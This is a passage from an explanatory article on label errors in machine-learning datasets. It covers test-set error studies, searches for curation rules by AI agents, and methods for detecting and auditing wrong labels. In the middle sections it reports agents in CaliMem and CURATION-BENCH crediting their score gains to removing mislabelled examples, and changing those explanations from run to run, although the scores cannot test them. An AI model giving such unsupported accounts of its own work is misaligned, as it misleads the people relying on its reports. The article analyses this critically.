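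The method also did well with human errors. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, its test accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 93.2% for the best of the older methods. The paper doesn't report how many of those labels the method corrected. But its proof relies on the same assumption as the theorem, that errors don't depend on the individual example.

### When training and validation labels share a fault

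Suppose the labellers again call 90 of the 300 huskies "wolf", but this time the 90 are the huskies photographed in snow, and the training labels have the same fault. One classifier learns from the faulty training labels and calls every husky in snow a wolf. Another learns from fully corrected training labels and makes no mistakes.

| Training labels | True accuracy | Measured, if the 90 validation errors fall on random huskies | Measured, if they fall on huskies in snow |
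|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 91% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Corrected | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The true correction raises the score by 3.6 points with random errors but lowers it by 9 points with the shared fault. With the shared fault, a search would therefore reject the correction, and if someone had already corrected the training labels, a search could raise the score by putting the errors back.

The class-level error rates don't distinguish the two cases. In both, 70% of huskies are labelled "husky" and 30% "wolf", which satisfies the theorem's second condition. A larger validation set from the same labellers would only confirm the wrong result, and so would a test set from the same source, such as the one in the Google Play study. Splitting the training set in half doesn't help either, because the huskies in snow are labelled "wolf" in both halves. The linear model would predict those wrong labels,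 so the method wouldn't change them.

### Errors in standard test sets

Until fairly recently, researchers mostly treated the labels of standard test sets as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five paid online workers, except in the two largest datasets, where they showed only a random sample. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick drawings, with an average of at least 3.3%.

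Correcting these errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the images whose labels had been wrong. On those images, the large network NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If such images had made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 overall. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic errors, which is the problem in the husky example.

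Image selection probably explains part of the reversal. Confident learning used a ResNet-50's predictions to flag images and suggest new labels, and this comparison included only images for which the workers preferred the suggested label to the original. ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do well on the corrected labels, and it rose from 20th to second. ResNet-18 has a similar design and may have benefited too.

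Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, later had seven trained annotators re-check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, not only flagged ones. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images showed objects from several classes. Measured against the new labels, the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet labels rose by at most 1.2 points, while that of general-purpose language models that accept images rose by 5 to 6. EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet labels, fell from third to fifth of ten.

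Some of the increase comes from more lenient scoring, since any of an image's valid labels now counts as correct. A fairer comparison uses the 2,763 images that have only one valid label and were previously mislabeled. On these images, EVA-02, the best model overall, came last with 35.6%, and the three language models came first with about 46%. This supports the idea that models trained on ImageNet labels also learned the errors in them. However, the annotators saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced some of the new labels.

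New images can be mislabeled too. ImageNetV2 is a test set of 10,000 newer images, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its labels are wrong.

Rankings can change much more when errors are common. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% and 62.8% of the examples in two benchmarks for systems that translate questions into database queries. They then corrected a random sample of 100 examples from one benchmark and re-tested 16 systems. Systems moved by up to nine places, and the one in seventh place moved to first. The sample was small, but before correction it ranked the systems much as the full set of 1,534 examples did, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, so sampling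 error is unlikely to be the main explanation for the changes.

### Checking only the mistakes

Checking every validation label is slow, so people often check only the examples that the classifier got "wrong". In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) gives the example of a classifier with 98% accuracy on 1,000 examples, where it is much easier to check the 20 mistakes than the other 980. But this check misses any label error that the classifier also made.

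Such a check can only raise the score of the classifier whose mistakes people examine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 validation photographs of cats and dogs have wrong labels. Classifiers X and Y each have a true accuracy of 92%, each predicts the true class for 40 of those 50, and their errors are unrelated. Someone examines X's apparent mistakes and corrects the 40 wrong labels among them. Y predicts the true class for only about 32 of those 40, and its correct predictions are still marked wrong for about 8 of the 10 photographs whose labels weren't corrected.

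| Validation labels | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Corrected only where X seemed wrong | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| All corrected | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The partial correction gives X a 1.6-point lead over an equally good classifier. If X is the current version in a label search and Y is a new candidate, Y would have to be considerably better than X just to match its measured accuracy. Ng considers this bias acceptable when the aim is only to build a product, but it can still lead a product team to keep the worse classifier.

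Comparing two classifiers only requires checking the labels of all the examples on which their predictions differ, because only those labels can affect the difference between the scores. This gives a fair comparison for a fraction of the work, but the scores themselves may still be wrong, and a search with thousands of candidates would need many such checks.

Reviewing a random sample of the remaining examples gives an estimate of how many errors a partial check missed. When experts looked at 1,000 ImageNet images that confident learning had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of the error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of these cases, however, the original label was valid but the image also showed something from another class.

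Showing annotators the model's answer when they re-check a label can add further bias. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators review 2,972 difficult ImageNet images for a second time. The annotators saw four anonymous suggestions for each image, including one from the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers matched the labels on 34% of the images before this review and 55% after it. Many of the changes were probably real corrections, but we can't tell how many without a comparison group of annotators who didn't see GPT-4o's answers.

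## What happens when the search is over curation rules instead of single labels?

The earlier estimates showed that correcting one label usually changes accuracy too little to detect. A search can avoid this problem by testing curation rules, which are programs or recipes that change many examples at once. One such rule is "relabel a cat as a dog if its five most similar photographs all have the label 'dog'". Changing hundreds of labels together can change the score enough to measure. The bound described earlier also implies that a short rule leaves less room for overfitting the validation set.

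But the score now measures only the combined effect of a rule's changes. As with the batches of changes described earlier, a search may keep a rule that adds new errors along with its corrections. It may also keep a rule that corrects no labels but raises the score by dropping half the cats from a training set with too many.

Searching over curation rules predates today's AI agents. *AlphaClean* (2019) searched for sequences of cleaning operations that scored well on a quality measure written by the user. *EDCA* (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to search over whole pipelines, including which data to keep, how to clean them and which model to train. It performed about as well as two established programs while training on much less data. Both systems combined ready-made operations. In 2026, researchers used AI agents for the search, which can write a new rule as code, see its score and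 write another.

### Agents that write the rules

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, from June 2026, introduced a benchmark for such agents called CURATION-BENCH. Its main task uses a pool of 665,298 examples from six sources, most of them images with questions and answers. The agent has to choose 10,000 examples for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Each round goes like this:

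1. The agent inspects the pool and its earlier results, then writes or edits a script that selects 10,000 examples.
2. The benchmark's software checks the size and format of the selection, and rejects it if it overlaps too much with the test questions.
3. The software trains the model on the selection, always from the same starting point and with the same settings.
4. It scores the model on eight sets of questions and gives the agent all eight scores and their average.

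A session lasts ten rounds, and its result is the highest average score it reached.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 examples chosen by the best agent | 33.7 |
| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 |
| All 665,298 examples | 37.1 |

The best agent, Claude Code, had only a description of the task and the tools for it, and averaged 33.7 over three sessions. Its 10,000 examples were about as effective as 100,000 random ones.

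In one session, the agent reached its best score with a rule that only set quotas for the sources, without checking whether any answer was correct. The rule reduced photographs from a collection called COCO from 55% of the pool to 20% of the selection. It raised the share of TextVQA, a collection of questions about writing in images, from 3% to 22.5%, and left out the examples without images. Most of the agent's ten attempts only adjusted such quotas.

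### How much of the best score is luck?

Keeping the best of ten attempts raises the score even when the attempts are random. The random runs averaged 31.9, and the best of ten scored 32.5. This 0.6-point gain is about what we would expect from chance, since the runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. It is also a third of the agent's 1.8-point lead over the random average, so the remaining 1.2 points are a fairer estimate of the agent's advantage. The weakest of the four agents, which used the language model Kimi K2.5, averaged 32.8, only 0.3 points above the best random run.

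The ten attempts in the session described above scored 33.1 on average, 1.2 points above the random average. Picking the best attempt can't have inflated that figure, although the agent did use earlier scores to choose later attempts. So the agent probably did find better data, but the improvement is smaller than its headline score suggests.

Two agents tested the noise themselves by keeping a rule and changing only the seed that decides which examples it draws. One score fell from 33.1 to 32.3 and the other from 33.3 to 32.4. Both agents were repeating their best rule so far, so its original score was probably lucky, which would help explain why the drops are large compared with the standard deviation of 0.3. One agent then planned to try seed 100, "to test whether higher seeds produce better draws", though the size of a seed should not matter. The other mixed two seeds, including 3407,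 the number in the title of the paper on seeds mentioned earlier, and scored 32.1.

Comparisons with other methods need the same care. LESS, which uses gradients to estimate how much each example would help on the target tasks, averaged 33.6 over three runs. The agent's 33.7 is an average of best scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable. LESS runs had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best of ten would probably score about 34.1. However, LESS needed as much computing for one selection as the agent did for ten rounds.

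When stricter instructions required the agent to adapt a published method in every round, one session reached 34.9, but another reached only 32.6, about the same as the best random run. Longer sessions also helped, and average results were still rising at 50 rounds. Luck would explain a little of that gain, since the best of 50 equally good runs would score about 0.2 points higher than the best of ten.

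All these results come from the same eight sets of questions that guided the search. The overlap check stops an agent from copying the questions, but not from choosing a rule that happens to suit them. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* recommends held-out evaluations for agents that can read their own test results. A three-way split like AIRA2's would have provided such an evaluation.

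Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the result of another experiment in the same paper, where the agent filtered 8.8 million image-caption pairs for a model trained from scratch. The model's accuracy averaged 16.6% over 38 tests, compared with 14.7% using the best existing filter in the comparison and 12.5% using a random half of the pairs. The standard deviations were 0.1 to 0.4 points.

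### One recipe, two models

A curation rule that helps one model may harm another trained on the same data. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compared 12 standard rules from biology, such as removing low-quality cells or taking equal numbers from each batch, on 55 combinations of dataset and model. Each rule kept half the training data. On one single-cell dataset, the rule that ranked first for one neural network ranked eleventh for another. On average, the 12 rules did no better than choosing half the data at random.

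Some of this reshuffling may be noise, because many of the recipes had similar scores. But a recipe's usefulness also depends on the model. Taking equal numbers from each class can help a model that neglects rare classes. If the model already gives those classes extra weight, the same recipe just throws away useful examples of the common ones.

Li and colleagues therefore had agents search for a separate rule for each combination, with 15 attempts per run in biology. They also gave the agents a written memory, which exposed a problem in the agents' reasoning. In one run, an agent was using a filter that kept only cells whose labels a classifier could predict confidently. It then tried balancing the cell types as well, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent concluded from this one trial that balancing doesn't help, and didn't try it with any other filter.

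CaliMem makes the agent predict the score before each attempt and write down what result would count against its reasoning. The agent then compares the prediction with the result and revises its conclusions. In one illustration, the agent expects balancing to raise the score by 0.01, but the score falls by 0.007. The agent records that balancing failed in combination with the filter used in that attempt, so it can still try balancing in other combinations.

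The narrower conclusion is safer, but the drop it explains may only be noise. The drop was 0.7 points in a single training run, and Li and colleagues list single-run noise as a limitation. Fixing the seed can hide this noise, because repeating a run with the same seed can't reveal whether that seed was lucky. In another of the agent's runs, a bug made it submit the same data twice, and the score was 67.53 both times.

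They also tested the two additions separately. These are the changes in score compared with a basic agent, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Added to the basic agent | Predicting the effects of protein mutations | Combining batches of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Memory only | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Both (CaliMem) | +0.98 | +3.36 |

Predicting the score did little by itself, but it roughly doubled the benefit of memory. The protein results are cleaner evidence because, in the task with batches of cells, CaliMem's instructions also let the agent choose which genes the model would use, while the basic agent's instructions forbade this. Some of the 3.36 points may come from that freedom.

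CaliMem beat the basic agent in 29 of 30 comparisons across five kinds of biological task and six language models. Li and colleagues also report that it beat training on the full data by up to 19.4%. That comparison is less fair, because CaliMem's figure is the best of 15 attempts, scored on the examples that guided the search. Li and colleagues call these examples a test set in one place, but the agent received its score on them after every attempt.

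### Searching with a small model

Scoring every rule on a large model takes a lot of compute, so a search may use a smaller one instead. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, September 2026) tried this on web documents for training language models. The experiment tests whether a rule that works for a small model still works for a large one, but it doesn't test label correction, because the documents have no class labels.

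Each rule was a program that chose 14.4 million documents from a pool of 553 million. It could use features such as a document's length, topic, repetitiveness and predictability. To score a program, Meng and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on 880,000 of the chosen documents. They averaged the results over four seeds, which halves the seed noise compared with a single training run. One search aimed for low validation loss, measured as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, and another aimed for high accuracy on 22 tasks. For each aim, each of three language models wrote 200 programs.

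Meng and colleagues then took the best program from each search and trained models of five sizes on its documents. These are the validation losses, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Random documents | Program chosen for low loss | Program chosen for task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
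| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

They report that AutoData had the lowest loss at every size up to 897 million parameters, which is true if we take the better of the two programs at each size. The program chosen for low loss had a loss 0.0009 lower than random selection at the size used in the search, and only 0.0004 lower at the next two sizes. At 897 million parameters its loss was slightly higher than random selection's, and at 1.3 billion neither program beat random selection. The programs sometimes did better on the 22 tasks, but those gains weren't statistically significant.

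Three selection methods designed by people led to a higher loss than random selection at every size. This is unsurprising because the validation text came from the same pool, so a random sample resembles it, while a filter tends to make the training data less like it. The pool had also already been carefully filtered, so there may have been little left to remove. The program chosen for low loss stayed fairly close to random selection. It took a third of its documents at random. For each of the others, it drew three documents at random, added some noise to their scores, and kept the one with the best noisy score.

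### Testing the final rule on new tasks

In *CURATEEVO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) tested their final rules on benchmarks not used in the search. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to use tools and complete multi-step tasks. A program turned records of earlier agents' work into training examples, and could add, drop or rewrite them.

In each round, they trained the model from the same starting point and tried it on a separate set of development tasks. Another language model then studied the failures and rewrote the program. The search tried to maximise

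$$J = P - \lambda C$$

where P is the performance on the development tasks and C is a measure of the amount of training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant λ was 0.3. If a rewritten program didn't raise J, the search went back to the previous version.

Because of the penalty, a higher J doesn't always mean a better model. C grows with the logarithm of the number of interaction steps in the training data. Under the paper's formula, cutting these from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers C by about 0.1, which raises J by 0.03. If P runs from 0 to 1, the search would make that cut even if it lowered performance by almost three percentage points.

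On three benchmarks that the search never used, the method beat earlier ways of curating such data by an average of 3.2 points when people had annotated the records and 2.7 points when they hadn't. This is better evidence than a high score on the development tasks. The search also lasted only three rounds, so it had little opportunity to overfit. But the program also produced notes that the model could consult while working, so we can't tell from the gains how much the training data contributed.

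### What a successful rule shows about the labels

If a rule's higher score holds up over several seeds and on new examples, that is good evidence that the rule suits that model and task, but much weaker evidence that the examples the rule removed had wrong labels.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 photographs come from an image search, and 300 of these have wrong labels. The other 8,000 include 200 wrong labels. A rule that drops the image-search photographs lowers the label error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and validation accuracy may well rise, but the rule also discards 1,700 correctly labeled photographs. Accuracy might rise even if every image-search label were correct, because those photographs look unlike the ones in the validation set. It might also rise even if the rule removed most of the examples of a rare breed, because the score is an average over subgroups.

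One CaliMem run shows how easily an agent can mistake a better score for evidence about labels. The task was to recognise five types of blood cell after training on 4,082 of 8,165 labelled cells. Training on a random half scored 84.9. The agent then ranked the cells by how confidently a simple classifier, trained on other cells, predicted their given labels, and kept the top half. The score rose to 89.8, which the agent attributed to removing ambiguous or mislabelled cells.

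This is plausible, since methods for finding wrong labels often look for the same kind of disagreement. But the rule had to drop half the cells regardless of how many were mislabeled. It also dropped about 61% of the T cells and only 27% of the others, which reduced the share of T cells from 67% to 52%. This change in mix probably isn't the whole explanation, because taking equal numbers of each type had slightly lowered the score. Another possibility is that the dropped cells were typical of the laboratory methods behind the training data. The validation cells came from a different method, so the dropped cells may have been a poor guide to them even if correctly labeled.

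The agent's later explanations are no more reliable. When it kept fewer T cells, choosing the most confidently predicted ones, the score fell to 78.3, and the agent concluded that T cells near the boundary between classes had been informative. Four attempts later, it tried a more varied selection that brought back some boundary cells. The score fell to 85.2, and the agent blamed the ambiguity of those cells. Both explanations could be true, but the scores are not a test of either.

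The rule that reached 34.9 in CURATION-BENCH began by selecting the examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicted worst before training. Many detectors would flag these examples as suspicious, but selecting them gave a score of 33.7, compared with 32.2 for random data. The agent then left out the 5% with the highest loss on their answers, which it treated as noise, and the score rose to 34.9.

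Keeping the easiest cells helped one model, and keeping some of the hardest image questions helped another. Neither gain shows which of the dropped examples had wrong labels. The agent in CURATION-BENCH had some reason to doubt its explanation. After it removed the supposed noise, the score fell by 1.9 points on a benchmark for hallucinations, which are things a model wrongly claims to see. The agent noted that some of the removed examples might have been correct and taught the model to avoid such mistakes.

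## What finds wrong labels more reliably, and how can a correction be checked?

Checking a training label by validation accuracy means measuring its effect on predictions for other examples, which is usually too small to detect for a single label. Several methods instead compare each label with a model's prediction for the same example. This gives every example its own score, and most of these methods need no trusted labels.

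### Scoring one label by hand

Suppose a training set has three classes, cat, dog and fish, and one photograph of a dog has the label "cat".

Confident learning, the method that found many of the errors in standard test sets, uses models that haven't trained on the example in question. One common version works like this:

1. Split the training set into several parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and use it to predict class probabilities for the examples left out.
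2. For each class k, average the predicted probability of k over the examples with the label k. This average is the threshold $t_k$.
3. Treat an example as a likely member of class k if its probability for k reaches $t_k$. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Count how often the likely class differs from the label, and use the counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. Flag that many, starting with the examples whose given label has the lowest probability.

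Suppose the model gives the photograph a 20% probability of being a cat, 70% a dog and 10% a fish, and the thresholds for those classes are 75%, 65% and 80%. Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the photograph counts as probably a dog with a wrong label. Each class has its own threshold because the model is generally less confident about some classes than others.

Margin scores need only one training run. Let $z_{ic}$ be the network's raw output for example i and class c, before it converts the outputs to probabilities. The margin between the strongest rival and the given label $y_i$ is

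$$\max_{c \neq y_i} z_{ic} - z_{iy_i}$$

which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their two probabilities. It is positive when the network ranks another class first. Since a network may memorise a wrong label by the end of training, people average the margin over all passes through the data:

| Pass | Cat | Dog | Fish | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
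| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.51** | **0.09** | **0.30** |

After the fourth pass the label looks correct, but the average margin, known as the area under the margin, is still positive. Averaging the probabilities before taking the margin instead gives log(0.51/0.40) = 0.24.

Self-influence measures how much an example affects the model's loss on that same example. If θ are the parameters after training on everything and $\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after training without example i, it is

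$$\ell_i(\theta_{-i}) - \ell_i(\theta)$$

With the dog photograph in the training set, the final network gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, so the loss is 0.11. Without it, the probability might be 0.20 and the loss 1.61, for a self-influence of 1.50. The difference is large because the network can't learn to call this dog a cat from any other training example. Removing a typical, correctly labeled cat might lower its probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, a self-influence of 0.05, because the network learns the same thing from the other cats.

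### A benchmark of detection methods

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared many such scores in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tables of numbers. They divided each method into three choices: whether the model had trained on the example it was scoring, how to measure disagreement with the label, and how to combine measurements from different stages of training. They tuned the networks using only noisy labels for the clothing and food photographs, but used clean labels and then noisy ones where they had added the errors themselves.

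Detectors are hard to compare if one flags 100 labels and another flags 1,000. Pickler and colleagues therefore had every method select exactly as many labels as were wrong, and assumed that an expert would correct the selected labels perfectly. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the expert checks the 1,000 most suspicious ones. They scored each method by the share of wrong labels it missed, which would be 90% for a random selection in this example. Because the number of checks equals the number of wrong labels, this is also the share of checks that go to correct labels.

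The table gives the percentages missed in eight of the image settings. With paired errors, all the mislabeled images from a class have the same wrong label. For confident learning, each row gives the best result from four versions.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Loss after training | Confident learning | Average margin | Margin of average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random, 20% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
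| CIFAR-10, paired, 20% | 13.3 | 23.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 20% | 12.6 | 13.7 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, paired, 20% | 49.3 | 37.7 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, human, 9% | 33.9 | 29.5 | 23.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, human, 40% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Clothing photographs, real, 38% | 32.3 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Food photographs, real, 19% | 43.8 | 44.5 | 37.7 | 35.1 |

The margin of average probabilities was the most reliable choice overall, though not always the best. On one set of medical measurements, it missed 30.6% of the errors, while a clustering-based method missed 20.9%.

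Paired errors show why the margin works better than the loss. Suppose a network gives a mislabelled image 45% for its label and 50% for its true class, and gives an unusual but correctly labelled image 20% for its label and at most 10% for any other class. The losses are 0.80 and 1.61, so the correct label looks worse. The margins are 0.11 and at most −0.69, which correctly rank the mislabelled image as more suspect.

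Real errors were harder to find than most artificial ones. The best method in the table missed 6% to 18% of the artificial errors in these rows, but 13% to 35% of the real ones. Anyone who tests a detector only on random label flips will probably overestimate how well it finds real errors.

### Influence on validation loss or on an example's own loss?

The data values described earlier measure an example's effect on the model's performance on the validation set. Tan and colleagues compared that approach with self-influence. Retraining without each example would take too long, so their method, Diff-In, estimates the effect from gradients and second derivatives at a few stages of training.

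At each saved checkpoint, a simpler estimate of example i's effect on validation loss is $\eta\,\bar g^{\top} g_i$, the learning rate $\eta$ times the dot product of the average validation gradient $\bar g$ and the example's own gradient $g_i$. Replacing $\bar g$ with $g_i$ gives the example's self-influence, $\eta\,\|g_i\|^2$. The validation score can be close to zero because no validation example resembles example i, but self-influence doesn't require a similar validation example.

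Tan and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in three image datasets and 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of wrong labels among the most suspicious fifth of each dataset:

| Dataset | Loss after training | Influence on validation loss | Influence on own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 28.7 | 84.3 | 91.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.2 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
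| ImageNet | 19.5 | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | 28.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 |

They also tried five larger selections, and self-influence found more errors in all 24 comparisons, though often by less than a point. Influence on validation loss did surprisingly well. A validation set can evidently help find random errors when the score reflects small changes in loss for each example, which the accuracy of a retrained classifier doesn't.

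The plain loss did little better than chance here, yet in the benchmark it found 87% of the random errors in CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate. The difference is probably because Pickler and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the noisy validation set was highest, before the networks had memorised most of the wrong labels.

### Finding errors after the network has memorised them

Li and colleagues trained a network on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 39.4% of the labels in their sample were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes they disagreed with only 0.6%, because the network had memorised the wrong labels. The loss of an early version of the network separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.98, but this fell to 0.76 by the end of training. Someone who controls the training can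 therefore save an early version and use its loss to find wrong labels.

Their own method is for people who have only the finished network and its training data. The gradient for an example with label y contains the factor $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of that label. As the network memorises the label, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the gradient almost vanishes. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels this factor:

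$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1}$$

This leaves a pattern that describes where in the network the example would change the parameters, but not by how much. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Average the patterns of all examples with the same label to get a typical pattern $\mu_c$ for each class c.
2. Write $s_c$ for the cosine similarity between the example's pattern and the typical pattern of class c. Calculate how much better the example fits the class of its label, y, than any other class:

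$$m_i(y) = s_y - \max_{c \neq y} s_c$$

3. Find the closest other class, a, and calculate the example's pattern again as if a were its label.
4. If $m_i(a)$ is greater than $m_i(y)$, flag the label and propose a as the correction.

A dog labeled "cat" combines a dog's features with the error signal for "cat", and the result matches neither class well. If the label is "dog", both the features and the error signal match those of the other dogs.

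The share of flagged labels also gives an estimate of the label error rate. If ρ is the true rate, R the share of wrong labels that the method flags, and P the share of flags that are right, then

$$\text{share flagged} = \rho\,\frac{R}{P}$$

On the CIFAR-10N labels, the method found 72% of the wrong labels (R), and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong (P). It flagged about 29% of all labels, which underestimates the true error rate of 39% because P was higher than R. A buyer who rejects any dataset with more than 20% wrong labels could still safely reject this one based on that estimate.

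The new method checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds, while training the four extra networks for confident learning took about 23 minutes. Confident learning's estimates of the error rate were closer, averaging 93% of the true rate compared with 74% for the new method. But it also flagged 4.6% of the labels in a clean version of CIFAR-100, compared with 1.0% for the new method. The new method was much weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.72.

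### What the signals miss

All these scores treat disagreement with a model as evidence of an error, but a model can also disagree with a correct label because the example is rare or hard. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two classes of points, one nine times as large as the other and each with five wrong labels. The model was less confident about the small class, so points in that class got the lowest scores, even those with correct labels.

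Chibane and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate the probabilities so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. After calibration, the most suspicious points came from both classes. They report that calibration also helped in a benchmark of 19 datasets, but they measured the classifier's loss after removing suspicious examples, not how many wrong labels the detectors found.

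Human review confirms that many flags are false. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, online workers rejected about four fifths of confident learning's flags in CIFAR-10 and three quarters in CIFAR-100. Relabelling every flagged example automatically would have spoiled far more labels than it fixed. Nguyen and colleagues show an aerial photograph of a meadow that looks rather like a forest. It was correctly labelled "meadow", but three of the four correction methods they compared changed the label to "forest".

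Detectors tend to miss plausible errors. In CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Li and colleagues' method found 54% of the wrong labels that belonged to a different broad group from the correct class, but only 28% of those within the same group, such as one kind of tree labeled as another. People make many of these within-group errors, which helps explain why real noise is harder to detect.

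A detector can also fail when a model learns the labellers' mistake as a general rule. In the clothing photographs, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and Pickler and colleagues found that most methods did no better than chance on it. A detector would miss the huskies in snow from the earlier example for the same reason.

Label errors are even harder to detect when an object has no label at all. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, studied pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of 7,481 street photographs where each pedestrian should have a labelled box. They had people search the photographs for anyone without a box, then asked several others whether each box contained a real human and what that person was doing. Each final box received about 48 answers on average. They found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were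 missing or badly placed.

Penquitt and colleagues then tested three methods for finding label errors, using the predictions of two object detectors. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. These methods can suggest a missing pedestrian only where the object detector has predicted one, and many of the unlabeled pedestrians were small. The methods still saved work, because checking a suggested box took less time than drawing a new one.

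### Planting known errors

A correction can also make the labels worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested three older correction methods in 18 settings each, and in 8 of these 54 tests, the dataset ended up with more wrong labels than before. They could count the errors because they knew the true labels. When the true labels are unknown, one can add errors on purpose and count how many the method repairs.

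Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels and someone has verified 1,000 of them. In a copy of the dataset, they change 200 of the verified labels to wrong ones and leave the other 800 alone. They then run the whole correction procedure on the copy. It restores 150 of the 200, a repair rate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 80%. It also changes 16 of the 800 correct labels, or 2%.

Spoiling even 2% of the correct labels can cancel about half the benefit of a correction. If 500 of the original 10,000 labels were wrong, repairing 75% of them would fix 375, but spoiling 2% of the 9,500 correct ones would create 190 new errors. The test on the 1,000 verified labels works for any correction method, including a search guided by validation accuracy, as long as the search doesn't use those labels.

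The repair rate applies only to errors like the planted ones. Random flips are usually easier to find than human mistakes, so it is better to plant mistakes that labellers make, such as labelling huskies in snow as "wolf".

Checking flagged labels matters too. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) planted wrong labels in 5% of the images in four medical datasets. With two networks already trained on other images, confident learning found between 0% and 42% of the planted errors. On RetinaMNIST, a set of eye photographs, only 26% to 36% of the labels it flagged were planted errors. The rest counted as false alarms, but some may have been real mistakes in the original labels.

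The low detection rates may also be due more to how Chaudhry and colleagues applied confident learning than to the method itself. They describe training one network on all the labels, whereas confident learning normally uses predictions from models that weren't trained on the example being checked. Pickler and colleagues found that, on the least noisy set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, one version of confident learning missed 37% of the errors when used normally and 77% when the network had trained on the same labels.

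Chaudhry and colleagues' own method flags an example if a network's internal features for it fit the other class at least twice as well as the given one. It found 80% to 85% of the planted errors in chest X-rays. But in a set of only 546 breast scans it found 4% to 7%, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of how well the method will work on another.

### Re-labelling a random sample

In addition to testing the method with planted errors, one can audit the corrected dataset itself. Suppose a correction changed 600 of 10,000 labels. Reviewers re-label a random 200 of the changed examples and a random 400 of the other 9,400. They don't see the old or new labels or know which examples changed, because seeing a suggested answer can influence them.

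| Sample | Wrong before, right now | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before and now | Right before and now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changed labels | 150 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 unchanged labels | 0 | 0 | 8 | 392 |

Only the changed labels can affect the number of errors. In that sample, the correction fixed 150 labels and spoiled 30, a net gain of 120, or 0.6 per changed label. For all 600 changes, this comes to 360 fewer errors. Each sampled change counts as +1, −1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.73, so the standard error of the total is

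$$600 \times \frac{0.73}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 31$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 300 to 420. The correction almost certainly made the labels truer.

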